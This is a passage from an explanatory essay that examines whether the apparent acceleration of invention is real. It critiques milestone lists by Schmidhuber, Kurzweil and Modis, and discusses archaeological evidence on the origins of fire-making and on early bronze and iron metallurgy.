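This doesn't necessarily mean that research productivity rose. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. When it solved the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary human research and a delayed increase in computing power could have arrived together, without any sudden contribution from AI. Less than a year of data is too little to rule this out. The measure also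 leaves out much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on the later training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

More direct estimates are uncertain too. METR (2026) cites two reports of researchers' own estimates, one that AI made them about twice as productive and the other about four times. Both reports advise great caution about these figures. METR had better access to one company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret it.

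AI has done less well at open-ended research than at mathematical proofs. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to work on them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A mathematical proof is easier to check than the value of a new research direction, which may be why AI has done much better in mathematics. But the study covered only two papers, and models are improving quickly.

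If AI doubled every chip researcher's productivity, it would make up for about ten years of decline at the rate Bloom and colleagues found. A fourfold increase would make up for about 21 years. Offsetting the decline for longer would require AI to keep improving or companies to keep adding more of it.

The benefit to the economy also depends on who is right about patents and growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, points out that if falling research productivity is the main constraint, a huge number of AI researchers is what the economy needs. But if Fort and colleagues are right, the new ideas would face the same obstacles after invention as the old ones.

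## Whether the record makes the past look slower than it was

Invention at a steady rate can seem to accelerate if people remember recent inventions better than old ones. It can also seem to accelerate if an author combines old events into one milestone but lists recent events separately, or if archaeologists measure old changes over longer periods than recent ones.

### Equal space for longer and longer periods

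In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber lists milestones that are each about half as far from 2040 as the one before. He measures the distances in 80-year lifetimes, starting with 512, or 2⁹. The dates below follow from his figures.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Some of the events |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BCE | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
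| 64 | 3100 BCE | Writing |
| 32 | 500 BCE | Greek science and democracy |
| 16 | 760 CE | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Guns, Renaissance, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft |

Schmidhuber allows each date an error of little more than 10 per cent, but some entries are further off. The entry for 1400 includes the Reformation, which began in 1517, and an empire stretching from Korea to Germany, evidently the Mongol Empire of the thirteenth century. Both are nearly 20 per cent off. With so many events to choose from, an author could probably find something important near any date in the series. Schmidhuber himself warns that he may have noticed only the patterns that suited him, because he would turn 77 in 2040 and hoped to see history converge.

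His alternative explanation is that people remember the same amount from each period, although each period is twice as long as the one after it. Suppose people have made ten important inventions in every century, and now remember five from each of the periods below.

| Years ago | Inventions made | Inventions remembered | Average gap between those remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1,600 | 80 | 5 | 160 years |
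| 400–800 | 40 | 5 | 80 years |
| 200–400 | 20 | 5 | 40 years |
| 100–200 | 10 | 5 | 20 years |
| 50–100 | 5 | 5 | 10 years |

If inventions occur at a constant rate, but the number remembered per year is inversely proportional to how long ago they happened, the gaps between remembered inventions can shrink from 160 years to 10. The number remembered per year then follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at the present. Schmidhuber also suggests that each period may get half as much memory as the shorter one after it, which would make the apparent acceleration even stronger.

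If the record makes the past look slower than it was, people in other centuries would also have seen history speeding up towards their own time. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who placed Western printing in about 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, they would shrink to nothing in 1540.

*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, by contrast, treats the acceleration as a real regularity, partly because a very similar equation, which reaches infinity around 2027, describes the growth of world population. But milestones would also follow a hyperbola if people remembered equally many events from each period, with the periods doubling in length going back in time, so a good fit to a list of milestones doesn't show which explanation is right. The population figures are better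 evidence because nobody compiled them by choosing memorable events, although the early ones are mostly guesses.

In 2012, Modis raised a doubt like Schmidhuber's after someone told him to add Facebook to his milestones because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. Schmidhuber remarks in *2006* that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance.

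Modis answers that a few milestones of the highest importance should be remembered for 700,000 years. He adds that his results depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for historians to have forgotten anything so important. This addresses forgetting but not the risk of overrating recent events, which is greatest in those same centuries. His list does include something like Facebook, since its latest milestone combines AI with big data and social media.

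### Kurzweil's milestone charts

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots a single series of milestones, from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows the time since each event, and the vertical axis shows the time from that event to the next. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall roughly along a straight line. A second chart plots 15 lists of milestones on the same kind of axes, several of which begin with the Big Bang.

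Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) objects that a chart like this makes errors look small, because doubling or halving a figure barely moves its point. The 15 lists in the second chart differ by more than a factor of two, with dates from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago for the control of fire and from about 5,000 to 40,000 years ago for writing. On a logarithmic axis running from ten billion years ago to ten years ago, even the eightfold disagreement about writing spans only a tenth of the width.

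Part of the slope is also unavoidable. If an event happened 50 years ago and another has followed it, the gap between them must be less than 50 years. Only ancient events can therefore have long gaps.

How an author chooses events also affects the slope. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whose list is one of the 15, compressed the history of the universe into a calendar year, in which each second represents about 475 years. His list has roughly one entry for each of the last ten seconds. From 4,800 years ago onwards, its gaps are all between 400 and 500 years, with no acceleration. Sagan's calendar determined this spacing, so his list is no better evidence of a steady pace than the other lists are of acceleration.

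The agreement among Kurzweil's 15 lists would be more convincing if the lists were independent. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explains that the data came from his own articles, and that two of his 14 lists were not independent because he had supplied the dates for one, which arrived without any, and the other contained his own guesses. Another list came from a biology professor's assignment on the Internet. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's average of 13 of the others.

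Technology Liberation Front also questions why "Countdown to Singularity" counts the telephone, electricity and radio as one event, when each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer. If they were listed separately, about 15 years apart, the events would no longer fit the chart's line. The post suggests that major inventions have appeared every 15 to 20 years since the Industrial Revolution, which would be a steady pace, though it accepts that technology has advanced faster recently than it did thousands of years ago.

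The post gives an imaginary list from 1906 to show how easily a list converges on its author's own time. It puts the printing press 450 years in the past, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. The writer jokes that this list would have put the singularity around 1945. But he chose these inventions in 2006, knowing which ones had turned out to matter, so the example doesn't show what people in 1906 would have chosen.

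In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line in "Countdown to Singularity" to the present and found that major inventions should have been about a week apart. Modis calculated in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 than in the twentieth century. Kurzweil replied to Drum that nobody can validly extend a line on this kind of chart, which shows only that change accelerated in the past. He is right that a logarithmic scale of time before the present can't continue into the future, so the chart also can't support any particular date for a singularity.

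Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, goes further and argues that the same chart drawn in 1800 would have pointed to 1800. That would be true only if people in 1800 had chosen different milestones. In Schmidhuber's dates, the gap between each milestone and the next is half the time from that milestone to 2040, which gives a straight line. If the time is measured to 1800 instead, the gap after writing is 52 per cent of it, but the gap after the milestone of 1400 is 80 per cent, so the line bends. Someone in 1800 with the same milestones could have worked out that the gaps were converging on 2040.

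In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that by "singularity" he meant a horizon that is hard to see beyond, like a black hole's, not a point of infinity. This clarifies his forecast but doesn't address the objection that the choice of milestones may have produced the line.

### Complexity calculated from the gaps

Modis's own method turns shrinking gaps into growth by definition. He says that a milestone is more important if it adds more complexity, or if it lasts longer before the next one, so importance equals complexity multiplied by duration. He then assumes that all his milestones have the same importance, I. The complexity that a milestone adds, ΔC, must therefore be

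ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔT is the time until the next milestone. Halving the gap doubles the complexity, whatever the milestone was.

In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) defends the assumption that milestones are equally important by arguing that each was big enough to reshape human development. He describes the method as a heuristic indicator, not a precise measure. The values below use his dates and set I to 1.

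| Milestone | Years until the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire | 400,000 | 0.0000025 |
| Wheel, writing | 2,914 | 0.00034 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 287 | 0.0035 |
| Industrial Revolution | 103 | 0.0097 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 46 | 0.022 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 46 | 0.022 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 28 | 0.036 |

The formula implies that the Internet and genome sequencing added about 14,000 times as much complexity as fire. That figure is just 400,000 divided by 28, and calculating it requires no information about what fire or the Internet does. The same formula gives a 16-fold rise in complexity for the hypothetical inventors who made ten inventions in every century, because the gaps between their remembered inventions shrink from 160 years to 10.

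A milestone's complexity can change long after the event, because it depends on when the next milestone comes. Modis had expected the next milestone after the Internet of 1995 to come in 2033, which would have given the Internet a value of 0.026. When he decided that the next milestone was AI, in 2023, the value rose to 0.036. If he had added the smartphone as a milestone in 2007, the value would have been 0.083.

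His grouping of events also favours shrinking gaps. He sorted 128 events into time bins that get longer further back, and turned the peaks into 14 milestones. One milestone combines the wheel, writing, bronze, the pyramid at Giza, Hammurabi's laws and the Mycenaeans, which span about 2,000 years. The transistor and the Internet are less than 50 years apart but count as separate milestones. Using longer bins for older periods has much the same effect as Schmidhuber's rule of giving equal memory to periods of doubling length.

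Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates to make his choice of events less subjective. But the few scientists who contributed had already seen his list, and each suggested only one or two additions. Of the 128 events, 25 came from ChatGPT, and Modis checked and edited them. ChatGPT was trained on modern writing, so its choices probably reflect modern views about what was important.

A bell-shaped curve fits the resulting values very closely, but this doesn't test the formula that produced them. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that Modis's earlier results could represent either the first half of a logistic curve or a series heading for a singularity. Modis wrote in 2006 that the S-curve fitted only slightly better than an exponential, and that the uncertainties were too large to take such fits seriously.

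### Rates that depend on the interval

Archaeologists can measure objects instead of choosing milestones, but the length of the interval then affects how fast change appears to be. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, studied 573 rates of change in artefacts, most of them from North America. He expressed them in darwins, a unit that biologists use for changes in the size of animals. If a dimension changes from x₁ to x₂ over Δt million years, the rate in darwins is

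(ln x₂ − ln x₁)/Δt

One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.72, in a million years. Perreault's artefacts included stone points, clay pipes, pots, window glass and houses, and he recorded dimensions such as length and thickness. He used absolute values, so a point that got shorter counted as much as one that got longer. These are changes in size rather than inventions, and the new size did not necessarily work better.

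The typical rate of change in a dimension was 21,989 darwins over one year, a change of 2.2 per cent, but only 348.5 darwins over a thousand years, a change of 42 per cent. The one-year rate could not have continued for a thousand years, because a 5-centimetre point would have grown long enough to reach nearly halfway to the Moon. Both rates come from the same fitted line, so the 63-fold difference between them is due only to the interval.

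Perreault gives two reasons for the difference. First, increases and decreases partly cancel out over a long interval. If points get 10 per cent longer in one decade and return to their old length in the next, a measurement across both decades shows no change. Second, practical limits stop a dimension from changing indefinitely, but the interval we divide that change by has no such limit. In his fitted line, making the interval ten times longer cuts the rate to about a quarter.

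Older evidence tends to have longer intervals, because decay and destruction leave fewer datable remains. Perreault found that the measured rate fell by about 44 per cent for each tenfold increase in age. He concludes that the interval effect at least partly explains why change seems faster in recent periods. His sample may also have missed some of the fastest changes, since archaeologists often can't tell whether people quickly changed their tools or a different group moved in.

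The effect should be weaker for anything that builds up with few reversals. If a quantity grows by exactly 2 per cent every year, its growth rate is the same whether measured over ten years or a thousand. Arrowheads can get longer and shorter many times, but a society that has learned to make steel doesn't usually forget how. Perreault was unsure how far his findings extend to other parts of culture, including the performance of modern information technology.

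### Objects that rot

Decay can also create a false trend in the number of objects. Suppose a society makes 1,000 wooden tools every millennium, and half of the surviving tools rot every 2,000 years. After 10,000 years, only about 31 from the first millennium are left. An archaeologist who counted the remaining tools by age would see exponential growth with a doubling time of 2,000 years, although the society never increased production.

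The record can also make perishable inventions look more recent than they were, because the oldest surviving rope or net may be much younger than the first one made. This supports Mesoudi's warning that such technologies may have become complex before stone tools did. We don't know how many early inventions are missing, because archaeologists can't count objects that left no trace.

### How much acceleration is left

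Forgetting could easily explain the acceleration in Modis's list since the Renaissance. The gap after the Renaissance milestone is 287 years and the gap after the Internet is 28, so about nine extra milestones in the first gap would remove the difference. The telescope, the microscope, the pendulum clock, calculus, Newton's mechanics and vaccination are plausible candidates. Historians haven't forgotten these, so choosing different milestones would be enough to remove the difference.

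The same explanation is very hard to believe for the much longer gap after fire. For the pace to have been steady over that period, people would have to have forgotten roughly 14,000 milestones, each as important as the Internet. Many early technologies have rotted away, but stone survives well, and even the most complex stone tools described earlier took only 18 steps to make.

The interval effect can't explain modern population growth either. It could distort Kremer's comparison, because he compared averages over thousands of years with a single decade, and prehistoric populations may have grown quickly for short periods before famine or disease reduced them. But growth of 2 per cent a year would multiply a population about 400 million-fold in a thousand years, so no early population could have sustained it for long. The world's total population, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice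 of milestones, rose from 2.5 billion in 1950 to nearly 8 billion in 2020.

A better test of acceleration would compare one measure, chosen in advance, over intervals of equal length. Researchers can do this for some technologies over several centuries. Using records made at the time also avoids the problem of later forgetting. For example, *Physics Abstracts* listed papers as they appeared, so Price's count for 1920 to 1937 didn't depend on which papers later scientists remembered.

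Researchers could measure forgetting directly by comparing reference books from different dates. If people remember five inventions from each doubling period, a book from 1800 should list about five from the seventeenth century, and a book from 2000 only about two. If both books listed the same number of seventeenth-century inventions, Schmidhuber's explanation would be wrong, at least for the past few centuries. His list for 1525 is imaginary, as are the lists his fellow sceptics describe for 1800 and 1906.

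Meyer made his list in 1947. If memory alone had produced its pattern, the gaps between its dates should have converged on about 1947, but they converge on a date shortly before 2200. Memory alone should also have made Schmidhuber's list, from about 60 years later, converge on a later date than Meyer's, but it converges on 2040. This evidence is weak because Meyer gave only four dates and chose them differently from Schmidhuber, but it counts against the idea that the acceleration comes entirely from memory.

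## What the history of fire-making shows

The word "fire" can refer to several achievements, though lists of milestones usually treat it as a single event. Fire use means exploiting or keeping a fire from any source, such as a branch lit by lightning. Fire-keeping is a demanding kind of fire use, because people have to feed the fire or carry its embers to keep it going. Fire-making means lighting a new fire at will. People may have used fire for a million years before anyone could make it.

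Any fire can redden soil, crack flint and burn bone, so archaeologists who find these traces have to rule out a wildfire before they can claim that people used fire. Repeated burning at one spot suggests that people kept or relit fires there. Fire-making is much harder to detect, because a fire struck from sparks leaves the same kind of hearth as one lit from an ember, and only the equipment differs. Some fire-makers struck flint against pyrite, an iron mineral that gives off sparks. Pyrite decays in humid air, and Sorensen, Claud and Soressi (2018), in *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis*, think that far more pieces have disintegrated than survived. The wooden tools used to make fire by friction also rot. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Sparking ancient fires*, writes that people who depend on fire light most of their fires from saved coals, so even skilled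 fire-makers may seldom have used their equipment.

### The earliest fires

The oldest candidates for fire use are open-air sites in Kenya from about 1.5 million years ago. At Chesowanja, for example, archaeologists found lumps of baked clay among stone tools. Gowlett explains in *The discovery of fire by humans* that the lumps could have come from a nearby natural fire whose other traces have disappeared.

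Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa is a stronger case, because the burnt material lay about 30 metres from the entrance, too deep for a wildfire to reach. Archaeologists had already found ash, burnt bone and heat-damaged tools there in a layer about a million years old. Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, then studied an older layer containing the bones of small mammals that owls had eaten. They tested the bones with infrared spectroscopy, which detects how heat has changed the mineral in bone, and with blue light, which makes burnt bone glow red through a filter. Both methods indicated that all 32 of the white and grey bones they tested had burned.

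The older layer formed between 1.79 and 1.07 million years ago, and the researchers think a date near the beginning of that range fits the other evidence best. They suggest that people carried fire into the cave and kept it going until it burned out, and that the fire ignited the owl pellets on the floor. Nothing in the layer shows that people cooked or could make fire.

Later research can also make the earliest date for fire more recent. An excavator at Wonderwerk had proposed that a white deposit in an even older layer was a hearth, but later microscopic work found no ash in it. Conversely, Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, detected fire at a site in Israel that has no visible signs of burning. The earliest known date for fire therefore depends partly on which methods archaeologists have tried, and where.

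There is good evidence that people kept fires by about 780,000 years ago at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, where they repeatedly burned wood in the same places and left charred fish and food plants. In Europe, several sites have traces of fire from around 400,000 years ago, and fire use seems to have become widespread between 350,000 and 200,000 years ago, though it was still uneven. Science Media Centre Spain's *Evidence found that humans made fire 400,000 years ago* quotes the archaeologist Andreu Ollé on the lack of evidence of fire at Atapuerca, a well-studied Spanish site of similar age. On the Indonesian island of Flores, the small-bodied human species *Homo floresiensis* may never have used fire. *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities* reports that only one of 3,155 bones of an extinct elephant relative showed burning, and it lay next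 to much younger sediment in which modern humans had built hearths.

### The hearth at Barnham

Until December 2025, the oldest direct evidence of fire-making was about 50,000 years old. It came from a few dozen flint handaxes found at Neanderthal sites in France, which had wear like that on tools researchers had struck with pyrite in experiments. *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) then described a much older site at Barnham in Suffolk, England. Its geology and fossils place it in a warm period about 427,000 to 415,000 years ago. No human remains survive there, but the fire-makers were probably early Neanderthals or a closely related group.

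The main feature is a patch of reddened silt about 55 by 30 centimetres and up to 8 centimetres thick. Quarrying had cut away part of it. In the area around it, 76 per cent of the stone artefacts had heat damage, including four shattered handaxes. The team fitted 25 pieces of one handaxe back together, all from a space 35 centimetres across. In the same ancient soil a short distance west, earlier excavators had found a single handaxe, which had no heat damage.

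Davis and colleagues used four methods to test whether a wildfire could have produced the patch. Under the microscope, they found haematite spread evenly through the silt. Haematite is a red mineral that forms when iron-rich soil gets hot. Soil next to the patch showed no sign of heating. Infrared spectroscopy indicated that some of the sediment had reached more than 750°C.

The magnetic evidence suggests repeated fires. Heat creates tiny magnetic grains in soil, so the team heated unburnt soil from the site in a laboratory and compared it with the ancient patch. The closest match was soil heated at least 12 times, for four hours each time, at 400 or 600°C. However, the ancient soil was much less magnetic than the laboratory samples, possibly because water had washed unheated clay into it. The team therefore concluded that there had been several short fires but didn't estimate how many.

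The fourth method measured polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, compounds that form when wood burns. The lighter ones can travel long distances in smoke, while the heavier ones tend to settle near the fire. Natural fires leave mostly light ones, but the sample from the patch had more heavy ones, as hearths do. It also didn't match the pattern that regional wildfires had left in the surrounding soil. This result comes from only one sample of the reddened silt. Still, a wildfire explanation would have to account for all four results. A burning tree stump might heat a small area intensely once, but it would be unlikely to do so repeatedly in the same spot.

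### Two fragments of pyrite

These tests show that people probably kept fires at Barnham. The claim that they made fire depends on two small fragments of pyrite, which have since turned into iron oxide but kept their crystal structure. One came from the ancient soil about 45 metres from the reddened patch, in another cluster of heated flint. The other lay on top of the soil and may have moved from where people left it.

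Davis and colleagues argue that people must have brought the pyrite from elsewhere. The chalk layer where it mostly forms lies about 70 metres below Barnham, and the only recorded source in the district is a quarry 12 kilometres away. Geologists had identified more than 121,000 stones from the region's gravels, including over 33,000 from around Barnham, and none was pyrite. If those 33,000 were a random sample, pyrite very probably makes up less than one in 11,000 local stones.

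The absence of pyrite from the gravels is weaker evidence than it looks, because pyrite decays when exposed to air and water. In the published reviews of *Earliest evidence of fire-making* (2025), one referee also doubted that rivers would carry much of such a dense mineral. But if rivers rarely carry pyrite, they are unlikely to have brought it to Barnham, and the soil there contains almost no natural stones. So people probably brought it.

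Their reason for bringing it is less certain. Neither fragment has marks from striking, and no flint from Barnham has the wear that Sorensen and colleagues found on the French handaxes. People could have collected pyrite because it shines. Another referee, Ségolène Vandevelde, was convinced that people had used fire repeatedly at the site but thought treating the pyrite as solid proof of fire-making went slightly too far. The archaeologist Wil Roebroeks is more sceptical. In *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making* (Metcalfe, 2025), he says the team did excellent work but "seem to be stretching the evidence".

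Dennis Sandgathe, who has long doubted that all Neanderthals could make fire, found the case "quite compelling" because the pyrite was close to burnt material. He thinks fire-making would have been extremely rare at the time. Pyrite is useful for lighting fires and there is little other reason for it to be at Barnham, so fire-making is the best explanation. But a single flint with wear from striking pyrite would be stronger evidence than either pyrite fragment.

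### How one find changes the gaps

If Davis and colleagues are right, the earliest known fire-making is eight times as old as archaeologists thought in November 2025. The table rounds the dates to 400,000 years ago for Barnham and 12,000 years ago for the start of farming.

| Evidence included | Fire use to fire-making | Fire-making to farming |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderwerk at 1 million years, French handaxes | 950,000 years | 38,000 years |
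| Wonderwerk at 1 million years, Barnham | 600,000 years | 388,000 years |
| Older layer at Wonderwerk, Barnham | 670,000–1,390,000 years | 388,000 years |

Evidence of earlier fire-making at Barnham shortened the estimated gap between fire use and fire-making by more than a third. It also made the gap between fire-making and farming ten times longer. Six months later, evidence of fire use in an older layer at Wonderwerk lengthened the first gap again, possibly to more than it had been before the Barnham find.

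The find also changes the apparent pace of invention. Writing appeared about 5,000 years ago, some 7,000 years after farming. If fire use began a million years ago, as the Wonderwerk date suggests, the French date for fire-making puts it 950,000 years after fire use and 38,000 years before farming. That looks like an acceleration that was well under way before anyone farmed. With the Barnham date, those gaps become 600,000 and 388,000 years, which looks more like a long standstill followed by a surge. The actual pace of invention is the same in both cases, and the apparent pattern changed only because archaeologists found two small pieces of corroded mineral.

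Any method that calculates growth from the gaps between milestones has the same problem. If fire-making and farming were consecutive milestones in Modis's list, the complexity his formula gives fire-making would have fallen by 90 per cent in December 2025, because the estimated gap between them grew.

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the first steps in technology, which he listed as sharp edges, fire and the wheel, took "tens of thousands of years", but they took far longer. Stone tools go back 3.3 million years, so between 1.5 and 2.2 million years passed before the oldest fire at Wonderwerk. At least another million passed before the wheel, which is only a few thousand years old. Correcting his figure helps his general case, because it makes the later acceleration larger. But the figure is too small by a factor of between ten and a hundred, which is far too inaccurate to tell one growth curve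 from another.

*Burn Selection*, a 2026 paper on how burn injuries may have affected human evolution, also describes fire technology as accelerating, with more developments in recent millennia than in the millions of years before. That is probably true, since furnaces, engines and matches are all recent. How much the pace increased is uncertain, because less of the older equipment survives.

### Neanderthals without fire

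Knowing when people first made fire doesn't show that they kept the skill. At Roc de Marsal, a cave in south-west France, Neanderthals left many hearths in layers from a warm period. Archaeologists have seen no hearths in the later layers and only a small share of heated material, according to *fiReproxies*. Sandgathe and colleagues compared seven Neanderthal-era sites in France, Spain, Germany and the Czech Republic, and found that the colder layers at every site had a lower percentage of burnt stone tools.

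This is the opposite of what we would expect if people lit fires mainly to keep warm. Sandgathe's explanation is that some Neanderthals couldn't make fire and depended on wildfires, which lightning starts less often in cold, dry periods. Sorensen objected that Neanderthals could still have collected fire from the wildfires that did occur in those periods. People who could make fire may also have lit fewer fires where wood was scarce. *Fire and brief human occupations in Iberia during MIS 4* describes a site in Spain where Neanderthals used fire habitually during a period of global cooling. But they showed no sign of climatic stress, so the site is weak evidence of what happened in harsher places.

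Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues (2025), in *Use it or lose it*, used a model to see whether rarer wildfires could make a group forget how to use them. Collecting an ember, carrying it home and building it into a fire takes practice. In the model, the number of experts, E, falls exponentially while nobody uses the skill:

E = E₀e^(−λt)

Here E₀ is the full number of experts, λ is the rate of loss and t is the time since the last wildfire. If a wildfire arrives while at least one expert remains, the number returns to E₀. If E falls below 1 first, the group loses the skill for good. The longest gap between wildfires that the skill can survive is therefore (ln E₀)/λ.

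Suppose the number of experts halves every five years. A group with ten experts can keep the skill through a wait of about 17 years between wildfires, and a group with twenty can keep it through about 22, so doubling the number of experts adds only five years. The regularity of wildfires matters more. If one came exactly every ten years, both groups would keep the skill forever, but a single wait of 25 years would end it in both. In simulations by Arinyo i Prats and colleagues, irregular waits were also by far the strongest cause of loss, and the number of experts was the weakest. For most of the values they considered reasonable, groups were more likely to lose the skill than to keep it.

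The model makes Sandgathe's explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that Neanderthals lost the skill. It assumes that each group was isolated and couldn't get embers from its neighbours. It also concerns the use of wildfire, not fire-making, which people can practise whenever they like. However, people who are good at keeping fires alight seldom need to make new ones, so they could get little practice at fire-making. A flood or a few deaths could then end both practices.

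### Peoples who could not make fire

Recent history has examples of such losses. Arinyo i Prats and colleagues cite a survey of 93 hunter-gatherer groups in which researchers found explicit reports that five didn't know how to make fire.

| Group | What observers reported |
|---|---|
| Onge | Collected natural fire, kept it alight and borrowed from neighbours if it went out |
| Yuquí | The same |
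| Sirionó | Remembered that they had once made fire by friction; raided nearby settlements if all their fires went out |
| Northern Aché | Remembered only some details of the old methods, while the southern Aché could still make fire |
| Warlpiri | Relied on factory-made matches |

The Sirionó and the northern Aché are the clearest cases of loss, whereas the Warlpiri replaced one technology with another. Hawks argues that people who organised their lives around fire, as at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, must have had a reliable supply, and he dismisses the idea that they depended on lightning for hundreds of thousands of years. But the Onge and the Yuquí relied on fire without being able to make it, so the hearths there are good evidence of fire-keeping but not of fire-making.

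The best-known example, Tasmania, is disputed. Some writers say that the Tasmanians, whose small toolkit led Henrich to his model of lost skills, could not make fire and had to keep existing flames alive. But a third-hand report from decades after the event describes a man rubbing a stick in a crack until the dust smoked and caught fire. Sceptics reply that he could have learned this from foreigners, and ask why the Tasmanians would have worked so hard to preserve their fires if they could easily light new ones. Hawks's point about saved coals weakens that argument, since people who can make fire often prefer to keep one going. The evidence is too poor to support either side with much confidence.

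### One invention or several

About 365,000 years separate Barnham from the French handaxes. People could have passed fire-making down for all that time, or lost and reinvented it many times. The archaeologist Marie Soressi told Science News, in *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*, that early fire-making may well have died out because so few people lived then. Nick Ashton, a senior member of the Barnham team, expects future finds to show that early fire-making was more common than archaeologists think.

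A rough calculation supports Soressi if groups were isolated. At 25 years per generation, 365,000 years is 14,600 generations. If a group had a 1 per cent chance of losing fire-making in each generation and nobody to relearn it from, its chance of keeping the skill for all that time would be practically zero. Even with a risk of one in 10,000 per generation, the chance would be about 23 per cent. An unbroken tradition would be much more likely if many groups were in contact, because a group that lost the skill could relearn it from another.

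The different methods of making fire also suggest more than one invention. *Minds on fire* describes two basic techniques among hunter-gatherers, striking sparks and friction. It cites a suggestion that striking was at first confined to Europe and reached other regions mainly through contact with Europeans in the past 500 years. If so, people elsewhere must have relied on friction before then. That wouldn't settle how often people invented either method, because knowing that fire could be made might have helped someone discover another way.

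Making fire by friction could even be older than making it with pyrite. Ollé thinks from his experience with experiments that friction is easier, but it uses wood, which rarely survives. *The Earliest Matches* (Goren-Inbar, Freikman and colleagues, 2012) argues that some objects from the Jordan Valley, less than 8,000 years old, are parts of fire drills. Most archaeologists had thought they were religious symbols, and they could be recognised as drill parts only because they were made of fired clay and stone. Fire-making by friction could therefore be hundreds of thousands of years older than its earliest known equipment.

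The history of fire is good evidence that major advances in early technology were extremely far apart, since every set of dates leaves hundreds of thousands of years between fire use and fire-making. But it isn't evidence that know-how grew exponentially during that time, or even continuously. Milestone lists can't show a decline, because each skill appears only once, at the earliest date anyone has found for it. If people at Barnham could make fire and their descendants could not, know-how about fire declined, but a list of first dates would be the same.

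## What the path from bronze to steel shows

Metal objects preserve more evidence of skill than hearths do. Archaeologists can measure how much carbon a knife contains and often tell how fast the smith cooled it, so they can trace improvements in a method as well as its first appearance.

### Why iron was harder to make than bronze

Bronze is copper mixed with tin, which typically makes up about a tenth of the metal. It melts near 950 °C, which a charcoal fire with bellows can reach, so bronze workers could pour it into moulds. The journalist Stuart Nathan spent a weekend making a replica of an ancient Irish sword for the magazine *The Engineer*. A founder melted copper with 12.5 per cent tin and poured it into a soapstone mould, and Nathan filed and polished the blade. He reports that finishing a sword with rocks, sand and animal skins would have taken six to nine months.

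Pure iron melts at 1,538 °C. Most pre-modern furnaces in the West could not get that hot, according to *Collections* (2020), a series on the history blog ACOUP. Smelters instead used a bloomery, a charcoal furnace that turns ore into metal without melting the metal. Carbon monoxide from the burning charcoal removes oxygen from the ore, while most of the other material melts and drains away as slag. This leaves a bloom, a spongy lump of iron with slag in its holes. A smith then had to reheat and hammer the bloom many times to squeeze out the slag and close the holes.

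The result was often no better than bronze. Plain iron is not significantly harder than bronze with 10 per cent tin, especially if the smith has hammered the bronze cold. Iron also rusts, and a smith with a bloomery could not melt down a broken iron tool and recast it. Iron becomes clearly superior only as steel, which needs the right amount of carbon and the right treatment.

### Getting the right amount of carbon

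A bloom usually contains too little carbon to make good steel. Smiths could add more by heating the iron in charcoal for hours, a process called carburising, but too much hammering at high heat could burn the carbon out of the surface again. Without quenching, the steel was only modestly harder than bronze. Quenching, or cooling the metal quickly in water, traps the carbon and makes the steel very hard but brittle. Tempering, or reheating it gently, makes it somewhat less hard but tougher. Smiths learned how to do all this long before eighteenth-century chemists identified the role of carbon.

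Craftsmen in southern India and Sri Lanka were making crucible steel by the late first millennium BCE. They sealed small pieces of iron in clay pots with plant matter and heated them until the iron absorbed carbon and melted. The slag floated to the top and left very uniform steel, but each pot produced only a small ingot.

Carbon also lowers iron's melting point, to roughly 1,150 °C at about 4 per cent carbon, so a tall furnace with a strong blast of air can produce liquid iron that workers can cast like bronze. Cast iron is brittle, and turning it into steel requires removing carbon. *Questioning Diversity (of Iron) in the Workplace* (Liu and Wood, 2025) dates the start of China's cast-iron industry to the sixth or fifth century BCE. Chinese ironworkers removed carbon by heating finished castings for a long time or by fining, which burns the carbon out of the metal in a stream of air. They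 were fining iron by the third century BCE.

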